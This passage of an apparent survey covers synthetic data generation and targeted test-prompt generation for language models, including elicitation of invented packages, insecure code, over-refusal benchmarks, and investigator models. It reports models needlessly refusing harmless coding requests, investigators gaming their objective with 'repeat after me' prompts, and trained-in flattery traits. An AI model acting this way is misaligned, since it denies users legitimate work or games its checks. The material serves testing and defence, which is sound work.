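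Training on questions written one per call made the models worse on average than no training. Asking for five at once raised the score by 3.7 points, and adding probabilities raised it by another 1.8. Much of the benefit came from requesting several questions together, which keeps the model's earlier questions in context as it writes the next one. Human ratings of jokes show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote them separately, 2.93 when it wrote five at once, and 3.01 with probabilities. For poems, the probabilities mattered more, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

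*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. It tested prompts on simple questions with many right answers and measured the share of those answers that each model covered. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the prompt asked only for all the answers and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A builder should start by asking for several tasks per call, then test whether adding probabilities helps with the chosen generator. Very long lists are a bad idea, since Zhang and colleagues saw quality fall when they asked for too many answers at once.

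The probabilities themselves are a poor measure of how typical an idea is. Lingo and Chhajer compared GPT-5-mini's estimates for 1,000 ideas with each idea's distance from the centre of the set. Ideas rated more likely should be closer to the centre, but the correlation was only −0.065.

### Keeping a memory across calls

Requests for several tasks reduce repetition within a call, but the next call still starts from nothing. Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, adds a memory that lasts for the whole run. Each batch goes through these steps:

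1. A program builds a new prompt. It lists the ten most recently accepted ideas, five from the most crowded part of the collection, and the number of ideas in each category.
2. The prompt also includes one of four directions, which the program uses in turn. The model must fill neglected categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from another industry, or work under an extreme constraint such as "must work without electricity".
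3. The model writes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each one. The program discards those with an estimate of 0.10 or more.
4. The program compares the embeddings of the remaining ideas with everything in memory, discards those with a similarity above 0.85, and stores the rest.

The researchers tested different combinations of these parts on packaging ideas, with 200 batches per run. The duplicates column shows how many ideas from the last 50 batches nearly matched one from the first 50. It gives the average where they made several runs.

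| Method | Duplicates | Clusters at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 5.6% | 2, 14 and 17 in three runs |
| Probability filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Duplicate filter | 0% | 9 |
| Probability and duplicate filters | 0% | 2 |
| Changing prompt | 2.8% | 17 |
| Changing prompt and duplicate filter | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 18, 18 and 17 in three runs |

Lingo and Chhajer present the absence of near-duplicates as the main result, but the duplicate filter guarantees it. The filter rejects every idea whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.85, and the measure then counts ideas above the same threshold. The cluster counts are more informative, and they show no benefit from the probability filter. Every method with a changing prompt ended with 17 to 19 clusters, and changing the prompt and removing duplicates worked just as well without the probability filter.

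Even the cluster counts are unreliable. Most rows come from one run, and the three runs with separate calls varied greatly. The counts also depend on the minimum size of a cluster. With a minimum of five ideas, the full method averaged 17.7 clusters and separate calls averaged 11.0. With a minimum of three, separate calls produced more clusters than the full method (32.7 against 19.7), perhaps because their repetitive ideas split into many small groups.

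A test with Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence for changing the prompt. The duplicate filter rejected 30.1% of the ideas when only the two filters were used, but 11.0% when the prompt changed as well, so the model was producing fewer repeats. Of the four directions, extreme constraints and borrowing from other industries gave the most novel ideas. Borrowing from other industries resembles the personas that OLMo 2's developers used, since the model is told to imagine a designer from aerospace or marine biology.

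Telling the model to fill neglected categories worked least well. The model made up 707 category names for 950 ideas, so almost every category looked neglected. A fixed list of categories would avoid this. The whole method cost about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 ideas. The researchers haven't tested it on code.

A strict duplicate filter can also leave too little data. In the exam-question test, the filtered set had only 54 training examples in its five largest categories, and a classifier trained on them scored 12.7%, compared with 83.8% for one trained on the unfiltered questions. The comparison favoured the unfiltered set, because the researchers tested each classifier on questions from its own set, and the near-copies in the unfiltered set made its test easier. But when they raised the similarity limit from 0.85 to 0.90, the filtered set grew to 164 training examples and the score rose to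 44.9%.

To remove duplicates after the run instead, the builder can group all the instructions by their embeddings and keep the one nearest the centre of each group. ProSec, a method for making code models write safer code, does this. Unlike a filter that checks instructions as they arrive, grouping doesn't depend on their order, and it gives a rare kind of task the same weight as a common one. But the instruction nearest the centre is the most typical of its group, so unusual versions tend to disappear.

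### Using several generators

Mixing models may add less variety than expected, because their outputs overlap a good deal. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to the same request. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured what mixing does to a trained model. They took about 15,000 human-written questions and had either Llama-3.1-8B alone or four models of similar size write the answers. They trained Llama on each set, and on the original human answers as a comparison. Then they measured how well the untrained Llama could predict the trained models' answers, using perplexity. A higher number means that the trained model had moved further from what Llama would normally write:

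| Training answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No training | 1.30 |
| Llama alone | 1.26 |
| Four models | 1.38 |
| People | 2.68 |

Training on Llama's own answers narrowed its output slightly, and using answers from four models reversed this. But the mixed set closed only about 6% of the gap between untrained Llama and the version trained on human answers. The mixture helped more with predicting human text, which Llama did better than before training and better than after training on a single source. People had written all the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much several generators would add to the variety of instructions. Given the overlap that Jiang and colleagues found, a good topic list probably helps more than a second generator.

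### Repeated rounds of training

Model collapse starts with the same tendency toward common output. A sample from a model contains few rare cases, so a model trained on that sample learns them poorly and produces even fewer. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows that collapse always occurs in a simple statistical model if every round of training uses only generated data. Researchers disagree about what happens when developers keep the real data.

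*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most pessimistic result. In its mathematical analysis of regression, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports less discouraging results from large-scale experiments. One round of pretraining with synthetic data didn't necessarily make models worse. Mixing in rephrased web text helped, though textbook-style text often did harm.

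A second line of work separates two procedures. Developers can replace the old data in each round, or they can accumulate it, adding new data to everything they already have. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse accumulation in a simplified case, where the "model" is a normal distribution and training means estimating its mean and covariance. Each round adds a batch that mixes new real samples with samples from the current model, without labels to tell them apart. They prove that the estimates approach the truth if and only if

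Σ (1 − αₜ) × nₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞

Here αₜ is the expected share of generated samples in the batch added at round t, nₜ is the size of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the whole dataset afterwards. Each term is the share of the whole dataset that is new real data. With batches of equal size, nₜ / Nₜ₊₁ shrinks roughly like 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Multiplying it by any fixed share of real data, even 1%, doesn't change that. A small, steady supply of real data is therefore enough in the long run, though that can take a very long time. If more than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it would with real data alone, and the higher the synthetic share, the slower the improvement.

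With no new real data, the sum is zero and the estimates never reach the truth, but they don't get steadily worse, because the original real samples stay in the dataset. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its value after the first round. If the first round has 100 real samples, that error starts at 1% of the variance and can't go above 2%, however much generated data is added. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse but can't by itself improve the model from round to round.

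Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues use the word to mean that more data stops helping, while in the work on accumulation it means that errors keep growing. Keeping the real data prevents errors from growing indefinitely, but more data may still stop helping. These results also come from simple mathematical models that train on everything they generate, whereas people who build instruction data usually filter it.

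Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested accumulation with real instruction data. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new questions, GPT-5-mini checked and corrected the answers, and the researchers added the results to the human-written examples they had started with. They then trained the original model again on the whole collection. These are average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

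| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |

Adding Self-Instruct data to the human examples gave worse results than using the human examples alone, though it didn't cause a collapse. The same happened with the other two models the researchers tested. To see why, they estimated Llama-3-8B's individual skills on school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Some skills that were already strong, such as questions about money, had improved, while weak ones such as algebra had worsened, because a generator without guidance writes more of what it already does well.

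Their own method, KITE, works against this. It first identifies the model's weak skills from its mistakes and asks for questions that need those skills. While the model writes, KITE raises the chances of less likely words by multiplying each word's probability by a power of its rank. With a power of 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three words become 40%, 40% and 20%. Finally, the model answers each new question several times, and KITE keeps the questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately. Little disagreement suggests the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and a lot suggests the question is too hard.

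Targeting weak skills mattered most. Without it, Llama-3-8B's average score was 43.2% instead of 45.2%, slightly below its score before training, whereas removing the change to word probabilities lowered the average by only 0.3 points. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores kept rising for nine rounds, though by less and less. The gains over human data were at most one percentage point, and the researchers didn't measure the separate skills again after using KITE. GPT-5-mini also supplied knowledge through its corrections, so the models didn't improve entirely on their own.

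In a separate test on Wikipedia text, Llama-3-8B trained repeatedly on text it had generated at a temperature of 1.0, and it became worse at predicting human text in each of five rounds. With KITE's change to word probabilities and its selection step, performance stayed stable.

Wang and colleagues worried that repeated use of a model's output would strengthen its biases. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by giving models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and repeatedly training them on their own output. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. In the tests where models wrote and trained on documents, it grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

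The exception was preference training that continued from the latest model in each round, which regularly made traits stronger. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. Luo and colleagues also restarted from the original model in every round, which is a good approach for anyone planning several rounds.

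## Generating test prompts for one chosen failure

KITE aimed its questions at skills that a model lacked, such as algebra. The same loop can target a single mistake that a tester has chosen in advance, such as a code model telling users to install a software package that doesn't exist. The generator then has to write believable requests on which the model makes that mistake, rather than cover everything users might ask. Variety still matters, because 50 rewordings of one request reveal only one weakness, but it doesn't help if none of the requests gives the model a chance to make the mistake.

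### The procedure

For invented packages, the work could go like this:

1. The tester defines the failure so that a checker can decide whether an answer shows it. "Uses unreliable packages" is too vague. "Tells the user to install a package that the public registry doesn't list" is precise enough for a program to check.
2. The tester picks seeds that create an occasion for the failure. Sorting a list needs no outside package, so a request to sort one will rarely expose the problem. Descriptions of existing packages make better seeds, because they lead to tasks that need a package.
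3. The generator writes requests from these seeds, using the same methods for keeping variety as for training data.
4. A filter removes requests that name the failure or demand it.
5. The target model answers each remaining request several times, at the settings its users would have.
6. The checker marks every answer, and the tester keeps the requests that often cause the failure.
7. The target model also answers a set of ordinary requests, and the tester compares the two rates.

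The filter in step 4 lowers the number of failures but makes the remaining ones more informative. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), a method for training code models to write secure code, separates implicit requests from explicit ones. An implicit request describes only what the program should do, such as run a shell command, while an explicit one also requires a particular unsafe function. A model that uses the unsafe function after an explicit request is following instructions, so its answer reveals little about its own habits. *PurpCode* uses both kinds for training, which makes sense if the model should also resist bad instructions. A test of what the model does on its own should contain only implicit requests.

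How strictly to apply step 6 depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to study a failure or train it away can drop the requests that never cause it, but measuring how often the model fails requires keeping them, because dropping them would inflate the rate. Any failure rate for the selected requests should come from newly sampled answers, since the original answers were used to pick requests that failed and would overstate it.

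### The elicitation rate

If the target model gives k answers to each of n prompts, then

elicitation rate = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the j-th answer to prompt xᵢ, and c is the checker's verdict, 1 if the answer shows the failure and 0 if it doesn't.

This average can hide very different patterns. A rate of 30% on 50 prompts may mean that every prompt fails in 30% of its answers, or that 15 prompts always fail and the other 35 never do. In the second case, the 15 prompts probably share a feature worth looking for, so a tester should also report the rate for each prompt.

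Published studies often use similar names for other measures. Some report the share of prompts that cause the failure at least once, which rises with the number of answers sampled. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 answers. Others count single items within an answer, such as package names. Refusals complicate all of these measures, because a model can't fail on requests it refuses and may look more reliable than it is. The share of refusals therefore needs to be reported separately.

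### Topics that a model is likely to get wrong

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) took an early step from general towards targeted generation in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. In their method, SELF-ALIGN, they ran Self-Instruct on LLaMA-65B with the original 175 seed tasks. They then added 20 handwritten types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or may answer wrongly, including questions about future events, real-time information and the law.

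For each type, LLaMA first proposed topics. After removing duplicates, the researchers had it write questions that fitted both the type and the topic. For example, the type "real-time information" and the topic "water" could produce "How high is the Rhine at Cologne right now?" Varying the topic gives different questions that are all likely to make the model fail in the same way. A tester can use the same two steps for code, with types such as "needs an outside package" and topics such as "audio files".

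Sun and colleagues wanted training data, though, so they didn't need to measure failures. LLaMA answered the questions using 16 written principles, one of which was to admit that its knowledge might be out of date, and was then trained on those answers. The researchers didn't check which questions it would have got wrong without the principles. They chose the 20 types using their own judgement of what is difficult for a language model, which was reasonable for questions about the future but would be less reliable for subtle coding mistakes.

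### What the generator learns from the target model

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, sort the methods for finding such prompts by how much they use the target model:

| Family | What shapes the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge only | A description of the failure, perhaps with a few handwritten examples | Asking a chat model for test prompts |
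| Offline interaction | Recorded answers of the target model to other prompts | Training a generator to predict the prompt from the answer |
| Online interaction | The target model's answers to the generator's own prompts | Rewarding the generator each time its prompt causes the failure |

Self-Instruct belongs to the first family, since the generator gets no feedback on how the target model did. This is true even of the strict version, where the generator and target are the same model, because the original procedure doesn't check the answers. If the tester puts successful prompts back into the pool as seeds for the next round, the procedure moves into the third family. For that family, Huang and colleagues mostly have reinforcement learning in mind, and they cite a 2022 method by Perez and colleagues as an earlier example.

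Their experiments show why feedback is useful. In one failure they looked for, a model gives a correct answer and then wrongly says it made a mistake when the user disputes it. A fixed set of tests for this was released in February 2024, and models released within a year scored almost perfectly on it. An online method still found the failure in newer models. After a few thousand queries to the target model, 45% of the prompts the method generated triggered the failure on average. On a second task, which tests whether a model uses what it learned earlier in the conversation, the figure was 19%.

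A perfect score on an old test set may therefore mean only that different prompts are now needed to trigger the failure. The 45% doesn't estimate how often users would run into the problem, because the researchers trained the generator to write prompts that cause it. It is also the share of prompts that triggered the failure, which equals the elicitation rate only when the target model answers each prompt once.

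Prompts written from prior knowledge don't depend on the target model, so a tester can use the same set to compare ten models. Prompts tuned to one model make the comparison unfair to it, because they exploit its particular weaknesses.

### Investigator models

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, combined recorded answers with live feedback. They trained a language model, the investigator, to write a prompt that leads to any answer the tester specifies. Llama-3.1-8B was the target model in most of their experiments. The training had three stages:

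1. The target model answers a large collection of prompts, and the investigator learns to predict each prompt from its answer, much as in instruction backtranslation. This gets the subject right, so that an answer about teaching leads to a prompt about education.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for one desired answer. The researchers compare how probable each prompt makes that answer and train the investigator to prefer the better ones.
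3. They repeat the second stage, with a penalty for prompts that resemble those from earlier rounds.

The third stage was necessary because some investigators learned to write "repeat after me", followed by the answer the researchers wanted. Such a prompt produces the answer, but it shows only that the target model can copy. With the penalty, the investigator used other strategies, such as opening with a heading or summary that naturally leads into the answer.

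The full objective has three terms, and the investigator tries to make their total as large as possible:

L = E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m)

Here x is the prompt, y the desired answer, p_m the probability under the target model and p_θ the probability under the investigator. The first term rewards prompts that make the answer likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when they are varied. The third penalises prompts that are improbable as text, such as gibberish.

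If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt in proportion to

p_m(x) × p_m(y | x)

The ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to its probability as ordinary text, multiplied by the probability that it leads to the answer. Suppose an everyday request has a probability of 1% and leads to the answer 10% of the time, while a contrived one has a probability of 0.001% and always leads to it. (Real prompts are far less probable, but only the ratio matters.) The ideal investigator would write the everyday request 100 times as often. A generator rewarded only for getting the answer would choose the contrived request because it always works.

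Testers rarely want an exact string, so in a second version the goal consists of a question and the verdict that a judging model should reach about the answer. For instance, the verdict might be that the answer attributes blue veins to a lack of oxygen in the blood, a common misconception. The investigator first finds an answer that would receive this verdict, then a prompt that leads to that answer. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 85% for such false statements.

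With investigators, most of the search happens during training. Afterwards, a tester can name a new goal and get prompts for it immediately, whereas most search methods start again for every goal. Training requires the target model's probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open code model. A tester still has to read the prompts, because a prompt that covertly tells the model to repeat the target output also counts as a success.

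### Requests that a model needlessly refuses

When Liu and colleagues trained models to write secure code in PurpCode, the models learned that an answer without code always passed the security check. To test whether a model had become too cautious, the researchers built XSCode, a set of harmless coding requests that contain alarming words.

The researchers used security terms from individual CWE entries as seeds to generate about 5,000 short requests. They followed the approach of XSTest, an earlier handwritten set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. For example, "Write a class that injects a logger into each service" would fit because "inject" suggests an attack but here means a normal way of connecting parts of a program. A judging model then removed requests that sounded unnatural or that favoured secure or insecure code.

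Six graduate students then read more than 3,000 candidates in two rounds and kept 589, about 12% of the original requests. This took 24 hours of work in total, a modest three working days for one person. It came to less than 30 seconds per candidate, or about two and a half minutes per prompt kept. People planning such a set can expect to spend most of their effort on reading, since generating the candidates takes little.

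XSCode's score combines two checks. It is the percentage of requests that a model answers with code in which CodeGuru finds no weakness, so both refusals and insecure answers lower it. The researchers compared several training methods on Qwen2.5-14B, and two other tests, which count only whether the model answered appropriately, help to separate the causes:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | XSCode (%) | CyberSecEval false refusals (% answered) | XSTest (% answered) |
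|---|---|---|---|
| Before security training | 83.9 | 90.1 | 86.8 |
| SafeCoder, an earlier training method | 51.1 | 26.3 | 23.2 |
| ProSec | 96.3 | 94.3 | 87.2 |
| PurpCode | 97.3 | 97.9 | 96.8 |

SafeCoder's low XSCode score is probably due mainly to refusals, since it answered only about a quarter of the requests in the other two tests. For the untrained version, the score doesn't show whether the missing 16.1% were refusals or insecure programs. The same is true for the large general models in the study, which scored between 84.7% and 87.6%. A combined score is a good overall target because a model can't score well by refusing everything or by answering carelessly. A tester who wants to measure needless refusals should record refusals and insecure programs separately.

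### Requests that need a software package

Invented packages are a security problem because anyone can claim an unused package name. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code, a user who follows the model's install command will run it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that people had registered about 1% of a large set of invented names within six months. At least 23 names that the tested models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

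Prompts for this failure are fairly easy to generate, since any realistic task that needs a package can trigger it. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four programming languages. GPT-4o-mini turned each package's description into a coding request, which gave 4,000 prompts. The target models then had to list useful packages for each request. This method uses only prior knowledge.

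Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HFUZZER*, use feedback from the target model as well. The name comes from fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Their generator starts by splitting descriptions of 100 popular Python packages into three kinds of phrase: the thing a package works on, what it does with that thing, and a further detail. Each round then has five steps:

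1. A program draws one phrase of each kind at random, and the generator writes a task around them. "HTTP/2 requests", "handle" and "styled HTML page" led to a request for a small web server.
2. The target model writes the code. In a second request, it has to give the commands that install the packages the code uses.
3. The program looks up each package. For the web server, the model named h2, which exists, and hyper-h2, which HFuzzer classed as invented.
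4. The phrases become less likely to come up again. Their weight falls by 40% if the model recommended no packages and by 20% if every package was real. It falls by less if the model invented a new name, for example by 12.5% in the case of the web server.
5. If the task caused the failure, the generator extracts new phrases from it and adds them to the pool.

The procedure therefore belongs with the online methods, although it doesn't train the generator. Zhao and colleagues also tested it with parts removed, in runs of 1,000 rounds against Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The complete procedure found between 54 and 184 different invented names per run. When the generator was just asked to think of coding tasks, it kept repeating itself, and the runs found between 0 and 15. Most of the improvement came from the phrases.

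The model writing the test prompts didn't need to be a strong one. Against Mistral-7B, tasks written by DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, exposed 184 different invented names, while GPT-4o's tasks exposed 96. GPT-4o's tasks caused the failure more often, in 29.9% of answers compared with 15.6%, but evidently drew the same names repeatedly. The elicitation rate measures how often prompts cause a failure, so a tester who wants to find many forms of it should also count the distinct ones.

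Another option is to start from questions people have asked. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts. They also looked for invented web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for automated build systems, all of which a program can look up. Most of the plugins the models recommended didn't exist.

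### Checking names against a registry

A registry lookup can mistake a real name for an invented one. For example, PyPI, Python's package registry, doesn't list standard modules such as os and json, which come with Python. When Djire and colleagues counted these modules as invented, the average rate for Python was 32.3%. It fell to 24.7% when they recognised the modules as real.

Some packages also have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, a program can correctly import cv2, but the package to install is opencv-python. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such cases as failures, along with packages missing from an outdated list. Every model's failure rate fell by about a fifth after live checks against the registries. HFuzzer largely avoids the confusion by asking for install commands, which require the package's install name.

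Whether a package counts as real also depends on the date used for the check. HFuzzer counts a package as real only if it existed before the model's knowledge cutoff, whereas Churilov counts it if it existed when the model answered. A name registered between those dates is real only under Churilov's rule. That rule fits the security question better, because an attacker can't register a name that somebody already owns.

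Even a correct lookup doesn't show that a package is the one the user needs. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier that assesses packages using details such as the number of maintainers. Half of the names their system flagged were on PyPI, and many of these resembled the names of well-known projects. Some of these packages may be harmless, so the classifier's result is less certain than a failed lookup. But a lookup alone would miss every name an attacker has already registered.

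### Rates for small and large models

Djire and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for Python. The first column of figures is the share of all recommended package names that were invented. The second is the average of this share across individual prompts. The third comes from prompts that told the model to use a package that doesn't exist.

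| Model | Ordinary requests, all names (%) | Ordinary requests, average per prompt (%) | Requests naming a fake package, all names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 35.6 | 20.7 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.1 | 18.4 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 12.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 21.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21.2 | 20.6 | 74.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 9.1 | 65.6 |
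| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 20.4 | 71.4 |

In each family with two sizes, the larger model invented a smaller share of the package names it recommended. The size of the drop depends on how the share is calculated. For Qwen2.5, the share of all names that were invented fell from 35.1% to 21.2%, but the average share per prompt hardly changed. The 1.5-billion-parameter version recommended nearly eight packages per prompt and the larger one just over two, so a few long lists full of invented names could account for much of the difference. The average per prompt is also flawed, because it counts a prompt as zero when the model lists no packages. Neither column is an elicitation rate, which would be the share of answers with at least one invented name.

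HFuzzer does report that share, averaged over nine generators:

| Target model | Parameters | Answers with an invented package (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-v0.3 | 7 billion | 16.47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 9.82 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 7.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 5.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 0.61 |
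| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0.26 |

The large models did much better than most of the small ones. Qwen2.5-Coder is the exception, but its low failure rate is misleading because it often refused to write any code for tasks that the other models accepted. Other models in the Qwen2.5-Coder series did the same.

A different small model did worst in each of the two studies. Mistral 7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on Djire and colleagues' Python requests but worse on HFuzzer's. In the first study, the models had to give only a list of packages, and Llama listed more than 11 per prompt. In the second, they had to name the packages that a finished program needed. The sampling temperature and the prompts also differed. A rate therefore depends on the model, the prompts and the way of asking, and a tester shouldn't compare a new result with a published one unless all of these match.

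Churilov ran nearly 40,000 prompts on each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented. A 2024 study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so openness no longer explains the gap. The small open models that Djire and colleagues tested still invent packages far more often, though on different prompts.

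Refusals changed the ranking here too. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among its package mentions (5.02%) but the lowest share of answers containing an invented name (2.15%). It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

Half of Churilov's prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half. Across all five models, 2.3% to 3.1% of the packages were invented when people wrote the prompts, and 4.8% to 5.4% when a model did. Generated prompts can therefore nearly double the apparent size of a problem even when nobody has selected them for causing failures, which is a strong reason to include real questions in the comparison set.

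### Requests that name a fake package

All those rates come from requests that leave the choice of package to the model. When the user instead asks for a package that doesn't exist, the correct response is to point out the mistake. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) calls failures to do this induced, and failures on the first kind of request natural. The two kinds of request need separate test sets because they test different abilities and produce very different failure rates.

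In the Python results above, naming a fake package in the request raised the share of invented names from 12–36% to 66–80%. It also removed most of the differences between models. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest share on ordinary requests and one of the highest on requests that named a fake package. The result from a mixed test set would depend mainly on how many prompts of each kind it contains.

Some requests fall in between because they name no package but invite the model to invent one. Raj and Sahu wrote 300 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, some of which asked for things like the newest and most capable library for a task. When their system flagged a package, it gave the model a second attempt. After that attempt, 0% to 10% of routine coding prompts still led to a flagged package, compared with 40% to 73% of the prompts designed as bait. Li and Gao likewise found more invented components when they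 asked models outright to recommend some. Such requests are realistic, so a tester needn't remove them, but they should have their own category.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, studied requests that no program can satisfy, including many that name fake packages. They wrote 270 of them by hand and gave them to 17 open models. A judging model, which they had checked against human labels, decided whether each answer invented something or pointed out the problem. For the 22 requests that named a fake JavaScript or Rust package, the results by size were:

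| Model size | Number of models | Answers that went along with the fake package (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 85 |

Model size helped much more with requests that were impossible in theory, such as compressing every file to a smaller size. For these requests, the rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. A model can learn from its training text that such an algorithm can't exist, but there is no text from which it could learn that nobody has ever published a package under a certain plausible name.

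The study also shows how to build a good comparison set. Dasu and colleagues made 91 of the impossible requests solvable with the smallest changes they could, for example by replacing the fake package with a real one that does the same job. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 such requests. Their failures on the impossible versions therefore came from not detecting the problem, and they had no general tendency to refuse requests or to avoid objecting.

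Small details of a prompt made a large difference. Models accepted a correctly spelled fake JavaScript package in 94% of cases, but a misspelling of a real package's name in only 14%. They invented material 64% of the time when the request presented the task as an example for internal documentation, compared with 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in the results, and the choice of model only 15%. A generator that always writes in the same style could therefore skew the measured failure rate more than switching the target model would, so a tester should vary the wording and the situation as deliberately as the task.

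## Prompts that draw insecure code from small code models

A model can invent a package whenever it is asked for a program that needs outside packages, but most security weaknesses arise only in more specific circumstances. A model can write a cross-site scripting flaw, for example, only in code for the web. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard instruction dataset led a code model to write code that a static analyser flagged. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary requests would yield about seven pieces of flagged code, spread over many kinds of weakness.

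Published code also yields few usable examples. For the SafeCoder training method, researchers went through 145 million changes to software projects and found 465.

Researchers therefore have a language model write requests that could lead a code model to produce insecure code. They start from a description of a weakness or from code that already contains one. The request should look like something a user would send, and it should be possible to answer it securely.

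### Merging a weakness with an ordinary task

Xu and colleagues' method, ProSec, combines CWE entries with ordinary coding tasks from Infinity-Instruct, a large public instruction dataset. It has five steps:

1. ChatGPT explains a weakness in a given programming language and lists the kinds of program in which it tends to occur.
2. A program picks out the ordinary tasks that suit the language.
3. ChatGPT rewrites each of these tasks so that it takes place in one of the risky situations.
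4. A program groups the new tasks by similarity and keeps the one at the centre of each group.
5. The target model writes code for the remaining tasks, and a static analyser checks it.

Cross-site scripting, number 79 in the CWE catalogue, shows how this works. The weakness arises when a web page includes a user's text in such a way that the browser treats it as part of the page. The wording below is invented, but it follows an example in the paper:

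| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Risky situation | A web application that displays text from its users |
| Ordinary task | Write a Python program that prints a list of messages. |
| New task | Write a small Python web app for a guest book. Visitors can leave a message, and the page shows all the messages so far. |

The ordinary task can't lead to cross-site scripting, because nothing it prints reaches a browser. The new one can, depending on how the model adds each message to the page:

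```python
# insecure: the browser treats the message as part of the page
page += "<li>" + message + "</li>"

# safe: the browser shows the message as plain text
page += "<li>" + html.escape(message) + "</li>"
```

With the first version, a visitor could leave a script instead of a message, and the browser of everyone who opened the page would run it. The request doesn't specify either version, so which one is written depends on the model.

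In step 3, ChatGPT must write a new task that sounds natural and fits into 100 lines of code. The task must not name or paraphrase the weakness, ask for insecure code, or explain how to write the program safely. ChatGPT drafts the task, checks it for unnatural wording and direct instructions to write insecure code, and revises the draft if it finds either. Since the same model writes and judges the task, a tester should still read a sample of the tasks.

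ChatGPT also tends to repeat the same situation, such as a page that displays a user's text. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled several tasks per query at a high temperature. This gave about 10,000 tasks for each CWE, which the grouping step reduced to 2,000. The total cost was about $5 per CWE. The remaining tasks were less alike on average than those in the full set.

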